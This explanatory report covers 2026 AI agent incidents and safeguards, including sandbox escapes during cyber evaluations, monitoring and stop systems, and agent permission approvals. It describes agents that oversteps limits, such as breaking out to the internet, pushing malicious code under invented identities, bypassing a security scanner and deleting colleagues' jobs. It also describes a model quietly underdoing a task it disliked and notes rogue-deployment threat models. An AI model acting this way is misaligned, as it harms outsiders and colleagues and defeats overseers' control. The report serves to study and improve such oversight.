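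Those replays started from runs that had already gone wrong, so a limit stated at the outset might work better. Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. In its later simulations, however, clear limits were not enough when the only solution to an exercise lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of those runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

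### Six runs in 141,006

The first review at Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.35

or 35%. For 100,000 runs it would be about 99%. A risk that seems negligible for one run can become a likely event over a whole testing programme.

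The calculation is only illustrative, because the runs were not independent. Four of the six runs that went wrong were repeats of one evaluation and hit the same company. Counting them as a single incident gives three in 141,006, which lowers the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs to 19%. The risk also varied greatly between environments. A properly sealed environment presumably added almost none, while an open one whose fictional target shared a real company's name went wrong four times.

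The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, but its transcript was not among the original 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would give the wrong rate. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This gives more confidence in the total but doesn't provide a better rate, because the search included training runs and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking.

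If break-ins come from a few badly configured environments, checking each environment before use protects every run in it. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is less dependable. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample, and a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs with break-ins.

### A hazard that looks for a way out

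A worker who tries to start an isolated mixer and gets no response has good evidence that it will stay off while the locks are on. A failed escape is weaker evidence that a sandbox is sealed, because an agent can keep looking for a way out. It might fail during a one-hour check and succeed in its twentieth hour, or with the help of another agent's discovery. This difference hardly mattered at Irregular, where the models left through an open connection that a basic check could have found, but it mattered a great deal at OpenAI. A newer model may also find flaws that its predecessor missed, so evaluators should test a sandbox again whenever the model changes, even if nobody has touched the sandbox.

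OpenAI similarly argues in its technical report that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, partly because staff keep changing the systems around a test and can accidentally open gaps. The company is investing in having its own models attack the boundaries continuously, and it wants several independent controls so that a single flaw can't defeat them all. Anthropic admitted after the Irregular incidents that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Continuous attacks should find more gaps than a single check, but they can reveal only the flaws that the attacking model looks for and is capable of finding.

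The factory rule is still a good guide to which barriers to trust. It doesn't count an "off" button as isolation, and a software service that can reach the internet is more like an off button than an open circuit breaker, however carefully someone has restricted it. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, so agents there can't exploit that connection. Removing it makes testing somewhat less convenient and realistic, since staff have to find another way to supply the software that a test needs.

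The analogy is also imperfect because the two locks protect different people. In a factory, the person who applies the lock is usually the one who will reach into the machine. An evaluator who seals a sandbox mainly protects strangers, and any harm to the evaluator comes later, as blame. Anthropic wrote that it was taking a blameless approach to the Irregular incidents and making fixes as if it alone were responsible. That should help the staff involved, but it depends on the company's goodwill.

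Evaluators would have firmer evidence that a test environment is sealed if they kept a written record of which routes they tested, with which model, and who at each company confirmed the result. OSHA requires something similar for lockout procedures. Employers must certify each inspection, noting the machine, the date, the employees included and the inspector. Anthropic and Irregular would have had to ask each other whether the machines were online before anyone at either company could have signed such a record.

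## Watching a test, stopping it and deciding when to restart

Some tests have to be online, and even a carefully sealed environment may have a flaw that nobody has found. In both cases, the people running the test need to notice trouble early and be able to stop the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took about an hour to shut down an evaluation in which agents had acted against real people, but the agents had first gone out of scope more than two days earlier.

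### The AISI incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing at the time.

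The out-of-scope actions began on Saturday 25 July. In the most serious sequence, Claude Mythos 5 chose a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, then invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. The sequence lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical paper that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which agents in later runs found and used.

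On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading.

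AISI notified GitHub before it published its account on 4 August. Together they removed what the agent had left on the site and told the users the agent had interacted with. AISI also contacted others who were affected. It has found no real-world harm, largely because a maintainer refused the change and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

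### Four causes and three lessons

AISI attributes the incident to four things:

- The agent was persistent. It kept looking for a way to finish the task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.
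- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet against outsiders or manipulate people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

The agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation. The model's persistence is hard for an evaluator to change, and a test of what a model can achieve would be less informative without it. The remaining factors were the instructions, the connection and the monitoring, all of which AISI controlled.

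Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Because the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI explained that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same could happen to any evaluator who reuses old settings with a new model without reassessing the risk.

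AISI will now require staff to justify internet access for a cyber test instead of granting it by default. It is also building finer controls over what agents can reach, like those it already used in its other evaluations, and adding live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. It will design evaluations assuming that a capable model may act outside its scope, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

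### Ten runs in 122

AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the rest in the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share affected | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

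The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not just luck. If the ten affected runs had been spread at random among the two models' 78 runs, there would have been about a 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having one or none of them. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The number of actions is even less useful for comparing the models, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

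These percentages can't be used to predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. AISI gave models a hacking task and an open connection, without classifiers, and in some runs used a prompt that made the task look impossible. None of those conditions applies when someone asks a public chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 1 run in 12, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 1 in 23,500. The two reviews covered different models and environments and counted different things, so neither figure is a general rate for AI agents. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

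The figures are more useful for estimating the risk of repeating the same test. If AISI had repeated the evaluation with Mythos 5 and changed nothing, and if each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going out of scope, five more runs would have had a 69% chance of producing at least one that did. With a risk that high, a team needs a person or an automated monitor watching the runs from the start.

### Choosing how to watch

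The alert at AISI came from general monitoring of network traffic. Such monitoring can detect an unusual connection, but it might have missed an agent that sent its deceptive messages through ordinary websites, because AISI expected its agents to be online.

Reviewing transcripts after a test lets a reviewer read the whole run and take time over difficult passages without disturbing the test. It can also uncover earlier incidents, which is why AISI is auditing its past evaluations. But it comes too late to stop the model from sending emails during the test.

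Live monitoring can prevent some of the harm, though the monitor has to judge a run before it is complete. Creating an account or writing an email may look harmless by itself. OpenAI concluded from its long-running agents that checking individual actions is no longer enough to track the aim of a whole run. A monitor therefore needs the history of the run and a statement of what is allowed. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise and to have the monitors follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise.

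A monitor that only raises an alert leaves the agent free to continue until somebody responds. A monitor that blocks actions avoids this delay, but its mistakes can ruin the test. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and ends the run each time. In a run of 1,900 actions, about as long as Mythos 5's at Irregular, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.999^1,900 ≈ 0.85

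or 85%, if the errors were independent. The evaluator would lose the longest runs most often, and might then underestimate what the model can do. With one error in 100,000 actions, the chance falls to about 2%.

One option is to block automatically only for a narrow set of serious events. Anthropic's classifier does this for escape attempts, aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Another option is to pause the run so that a reviewer can resume it after a false alarm.

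Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so a model that loses the reward when a monitor ends a task may learn to behave in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this. It had also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because a model may learn to hide what it is thinking, which would make monitors that read its reasoning less reliable.

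### Who responds, and how much it costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that combines automated and human review. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces (roughly a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system.

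The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass before a pause. An agent can send many emails in that time, but the delay is still a great improvement on two days.

The most useful part of the rule is probably its default. It would have required the on-call staff who let an ExploitGym run continue in June to show that nothing was wrong. It also makes the decision easier for an engineer called at three in the morning, who no longer needs to be certain of a problem before interrupting an expensive training run.

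OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though this varies considerably between kinds of work. By August, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of its Astra model with tools.

The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, not to all its spending on computing. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, that would add about 10% to the total, and if it monitored a tenth, about 2%. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For a small evaluator with a hundred runs, the extra computing may well cost less than several days of staff time spent reconstructing an incident.

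### A stop that works

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown system failed, and staff did not stop the run by hand until two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to this alert, they missed its deadline by about two hours. A later review found earlier or separate attempts that the monitoring had not flagged.

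In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitor sends Control Room the run's identity. When that run next asks the model for output, the computers that operate the model check whether the run still has permission, and refuse the request. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

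If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the runs it covers get no output until it works again. In September, by contrast, the run kept going when the stop system broke. The drawback is that one fault could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. That seems acceptable for experiments, which can wait, but it would be harder to accept for a service that a hospital depended on.

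The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Cutting off the model also doesn't stop programs the agent has already started or close accounts it has opened elsewhere. AISI had to end the runs and isolate its machines, then work with GitHub to clean up.

The person watching a run should be able to stop it without asking for approval, because the manager who could approve may be asleep or responsible for the test's deadline. Someone also has to be on duty at weekends, when both the AISI and the September incidents began. In an outside evaluation, the evaluator can shut down the machines and the developer can cut off the model, so each needs a contact at the other organisation who will act immediately. The organisations should also agree on procedures and safeguards before an emergency. A source told Axios that the companies involved in the Irregular tests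 had not fully agreed on these (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

Stopping a run safely also requires a good record. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the AISI incident that organisations will have to work out how to establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence when an agent affects outside systems. For a tester, this means being able to answer some practical questions:

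- Who approved the internet connection and turned off the classifiers, and why?
- What exactly did the prompt allow?
- Which model and account took each action?
- When did the alert arrive, who read it, and what did they decide?

AISI staff had a good answer to the first question, because open access was the institute's standard practice. The record should also protect people who stop a run that turns out to be harmless, by showing what they knew at the time. Otherwise the next person may wait for more evidence before stopping a run.

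### What the companies paused

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused testing and training after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI paused again in September.

| Paused work | Length of pause | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of pre-release models | Over by 31 August | Testers commit to its practices on isolation, scope and live monitoring |
| Anthropic: its own cyber tests | Brief | Live classifier, with stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes |
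| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Live classifier adapted for training, plus manual review or an updated classifier for some environments |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards |
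| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, after 20 September | 11 days | Completed security investigation and upgrades |

OpenAI restricted its internal work in August for two reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, it halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, it also said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

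Anthropic's conditions are mostly about containment and monitoring, and an outsider with access could check many of them, such as whether a classifier is running. But Anthropic restarted most of the work before it had finished investigating why its models had behaved as they did, and before a planned independent review by METR. For its largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence about the model itself as well as its surroundings. This condition is more demanding in principle, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

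Both approaches can fail in practice. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only a day. The two-week pause in August led to much more thorough changes, but these were also insufficient, as Kahn wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and required each flagged environment to pass a new review before returning. Human reviewers still wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

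A company also has to decide which version of the model to restart with, because better isolation doesn't change what a model has already learned. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and continued from an earlier saved copy. After the September escape OpenAI said it would begin new training runs to remove the model's tendency to misbehave, Forkast reported.

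It is less clear who has the final say on restarting. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for deploying advanced capabilities, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. If restarts work the same way, the people deciding are also under pressure to release products. A company could adapt the factory rule on personal locks by requiring someone on the team that stopped the run to sign a statement that the original problem is fixed.

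### The run that OpenAI held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It had trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in its largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That training run was probably not the one on hold, since OpenAI would have had to start it, finish it and test the result in just over two weeks.

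After the September escape, OpenAI halted all training on its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models and now barred internet access during frontier training, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It is unclear whether the run held in August is part of this work.

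OpenAI now trains these models in an offline environment and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the live internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and pauses the run. OpenAI accepts that a more capable model might still get through these defenses.

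## Using unreleased agents in everyday work

OpenAI can keep a model offline during training, but an agent without access to the company's systems would be of little use to an engineer. To fix a fault in the company's software, the agent has to read the real code, run commands on machines that colleagues also use, and log in to internal services. It may do all this under the engineer's name.

In everyday work, people set their own tasks without an agreed list of targets, often in a sentence or two, and then turn to something else while the agent works. A team preparing a test can agree on the targets beforehand and watch the run.

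Companies also give agents much more access than they used to. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, by 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a single failure could do more and more damage as agents become more capable and reach more systems.

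Staff use the most powerful systems for months before release, as Acharya and Delaney point out in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, and some systems may never be released. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that more than two dozen people told Axios the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

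### From a reasonable request to an outcome nobody approved

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs running on a cluster (a group of linked computers), picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Looking up the jobs was harmless, and the user did want one cancelled, but the agent guessed which one, and that job could have belonged to someone else.

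Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate working copies of a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may only have meant the copies on their own computer. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching for other credentials. In a third, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal cluster.

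Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent reads. The agent may also be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes become more of a problem as tasks get longer, because the agent makes more guesses and builds each one on the last. If the agent picks the wrong job to delete, a user who is watching may notice, but one who returns hours later may find that the agent has deleted the job and reorganised the rest of the work around its absence.

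### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and some staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this limited use revealed behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed.

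Previous models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In an internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published its method.

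Staff quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Reading the contest rules, improving the method and submitting the result are normal steps for a contestant, but together they made a piece of OpenAI's research public against an explicit instruction.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it found a way around the scanner. It told the user that it was doing this. Anyone reading its comments at the time could have stepped in, but the user may not be reading during a task that runs for hours or days.

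OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

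OpenAI then put the model back in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The replay shows an improvement, but it doesn't give a reliable miss rate, because OpenAI gave no counts and the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

Some of the missed actions could still have mattered to colleagues. In one case, after a computing resource it had been using disappeared, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. It had no good reason to do so. In another, its commands kept freezing, so it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The model also once started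 a second agent session with weaker permission checks, which the work did not require.

OpenAI's new monitoring did not stop any of these actions. The agent still didn't get into the colleagues' machines, presumably because its credentials didn't work there, and the running processes survived because of a timeout. Limits on access are a more dependable protection than a timeout.

OpenAI restored limited access and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That may well be right, but the statement is less reassuring because on the same day OpenAI linked its own test agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which it had missed for days.

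### Agents that nobody was watching

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes agents that caused worse trouble for colleagues. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The agents weren't logged, and Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover the employee's use either.

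According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered the agents because of the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the report, monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

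Even where Anthropic monitored internal agents, it often checked only a sample of their work after the fact. It sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools and 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools. People then read about 50 runs a week. A sample like this can reveal a behavior that recurs across thousands of sessions, but it is little help to an engineer whose agent takes a single destructive action, which has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled at the 0.2% rate. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

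An agent can also cause problems by doing less than its user asked without saying so. As part of a controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Staff discovered this three days later, when someone went through the experiment's notebook by hand. Mowshowitz thinks Claude had some reason to hesitate, but agrees that it should have refused openly. A researcher who doesn't know about a refusal may draw conclusions from incomplete work and present them under their own name.

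### What METR could see

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most serious case of unwatched agents, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR combined this evidence with its own tests and public sources to assess agents' means (which harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means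 to make one very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

This is a judgment about what agents could have done, and METR depended on the companies for much of the evidence. The companies had no approval rights over the published report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information, and could remove non-public details about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Its later review of Anthropic's Risk Report rested on less evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version.

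Employees can use METR's findings as a warning about the tools they work with, but only the company's own records can establish what one agent did under one person's account on a particular night.

### Limiting the damage

A developer has six main ways to protect staff who use these agents and the colleagues who share systems with them. The cases above give some idea of how each measure could have helped.

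| Choice | Where it could have helped | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the agent | An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials | Stop the agent from misusing its own account |
| Narrow permissions | An agent deleted a large number of jobs | Help when the task needs the dangerous permission |
| Backups | An agent deleted branches on a shared server | Make published material private again |
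| Approval for irreversible actions | A model published research on GitHub | Make the person read the request carefully |
| Logs that the user can see | Anthropic couldn't establish why the jobs disappeared | Prevent the damage |
| Stop control | A long task goes off course while the user is watching | Undo what the agent has already done |

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes an account for an agent that does one routine job, such as sorting support tickets. The account has only the access that job requires and no human identity attached. An agent that helps a particular engineer needs some connection to that person. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gets a temporary credential for each session, with fewer rights than the user has. An administrator can cancel the credential without locking the user out. If the log also records the agent and the person who started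 it, a colleague who receives a strange email knows whom to ask, and knows that this person may not have written it.

Narrow permissions would probably have helped most in the deletion case. The mistake Anthropic suspects the agent made would have been harmless if agents could delete only the jobs they had created. But someone has to work out what access each task needs, and users tend to grant far more than that to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had set up a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

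The settings also have to apply to any agents that the first one starts. In the deletion case, old instructions switched off the permission checks for a whole group of agents. A developer could avoid this by enforcing permissions and logging on the cluster itself, where neither an employee's old settings nor an agent can change them. A stop control should stop every agent working on the task. If it stops only the first one, the user may believe that they have all stopped.

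Developers can give an agent more freedom where backups make mistakes easy to reverse. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most approvals from the user, but the agent can edit files inside a project without a check because the user can review the changes in the project's version history. A training job that has been running for a week needs regular saved copies for similar protection, and no backup can undo an email that has already reached a customer.

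### Whether people read what they approve

The simplest way to keep an employee in control is to have the agent ask before each risky action. Anthropic's figures suggest that this works badly when the requests are frequent. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests according to Anthropic's earlier articles, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

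The testers took part in what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published enough figures to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
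|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have let through 116 dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have let through 110. Adding a person to every decision would therefore have stopped only six more, and it would have interrupted everyone constantly.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. An engineer whose own training job is at stake may read each request more carefully. Fatigue probably also contributed, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even 17% is very low, so asking for approval less often won't be enough by itself.

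Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Auto mode is the default inside Anthropic, and Willison quotes staff as saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses it. In one session there, auto mode's classifier stopped an agent that was trying to end processes across roughly 2,000 computing units. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The employee who started the session could have unintentionally caused many colleagues to lose their work.

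In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also left out actions that nobody noticed, since it included only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

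Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when customers let agents work for longer. An outside group, Apollo Research, did some of the testing. It attacked the classifier with dangerous actions inserted into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo kept some of these attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them.

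People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. A developer could ask the employee to approve the plan at the start, let a classifier check the ordinary steps, and ask the employee again only before actions that are irreversible or affect other people. These later requests should describe the consequences in plain words, such as "This will delete 212 jobs, 190 of which belong to colleagues", because an employee is much less likely to approve that by accident than a line of code.

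For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. A second employee who isn't working on the task may be better able to do this than the one who has been approving the agent's actions for hours.

### Who should answer for the damage

When an employee follows the rules and an agent still causes damage, the company should be responsible. The company chose the model, decided what the model could access and set up the monitoring, and it gets most of the benefit from the faster work. If the company also built the model, it can't blame a supplier. It should restore the lost work or compensate whoever lost it, without first establishing that an employee was at fault.

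The best objection is that the employee is closest to the task and may be the only person who could have noticed the problem in time. Employees who were never held responsible might assign reckless tasks and stop watching what the agent does. A company can reasonably expect staff to use agents only for approved purposes, leave the protections on, stop a run when they see something wrong, and report it quickly. An employee who knowingly turns off logging to save time, for example, has broken a rule they could have followed.

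Clicking "approve" is much weaker evidence of fault. A company that knows most people miss a clearly dangerous command can't fairly treat the click as informed consent. It also can't rely on a rule it knows people ignore. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If the same were true inside a company that officially required those checks, punishing only the employee whose agent happened to delete something would be arbitrary.

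Missing records should count against the company when they leave it unclear whether the employee's instruction was sensible, as in the deletion case, because the company decides what to log.

Vague instructions are the hardest case. "Clean up old branches" would be a careless computer command, but colleagues talk to one another like this every day, and companies offer agents as tools that understand ordinary language. If the company's rules don't specify how precise an instruction must be, an employee who gives a vague one hasn't broken them. After the first time an agent deletes the wrong branches, the company can make it ask which ones the user means.

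## Finding out whether the work harms people's mental health

Psychological harm is harder to detect than a job deleted by an agent, which the engineer usually notices eventually because something is missing. The harm can build up over months, and the people it affects most may hide it or leave before anyone asks.

There is more research on content moderators than on red-teamers, but not much on either. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few very recent studies had tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and that there was little agreement on what to measure.

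### Reviewing harmful content and helping to produce it

Content moderators usually judge material that other people made, checking one flagged video after another against the platform's rules. Some AI contractors do similar work when they label a model's answers as acceptable or harmful.

A red-teamer has to get the model to produce harmful content, often by writing as the kind of person who would want it. If the model refuses, the red-teamer tries again with a better story. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

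Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks in addition to those of moderation. This is hard to test because many people do both kinds of work. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 content workers in mid-2023. Only nine did any red-teaming, and five of those also moderated content or labelled data. If one of those five sleeps badly, a researcher can't easily tell which part of the job is responsible.

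Some red-teamers rarely see anything disturbing. For example, an evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a network mostly reads computer commands. The research below is about people who work with violent, sexual or hateful content, so it is weak evidence about the evaluator's job.

### How the work might cause harm

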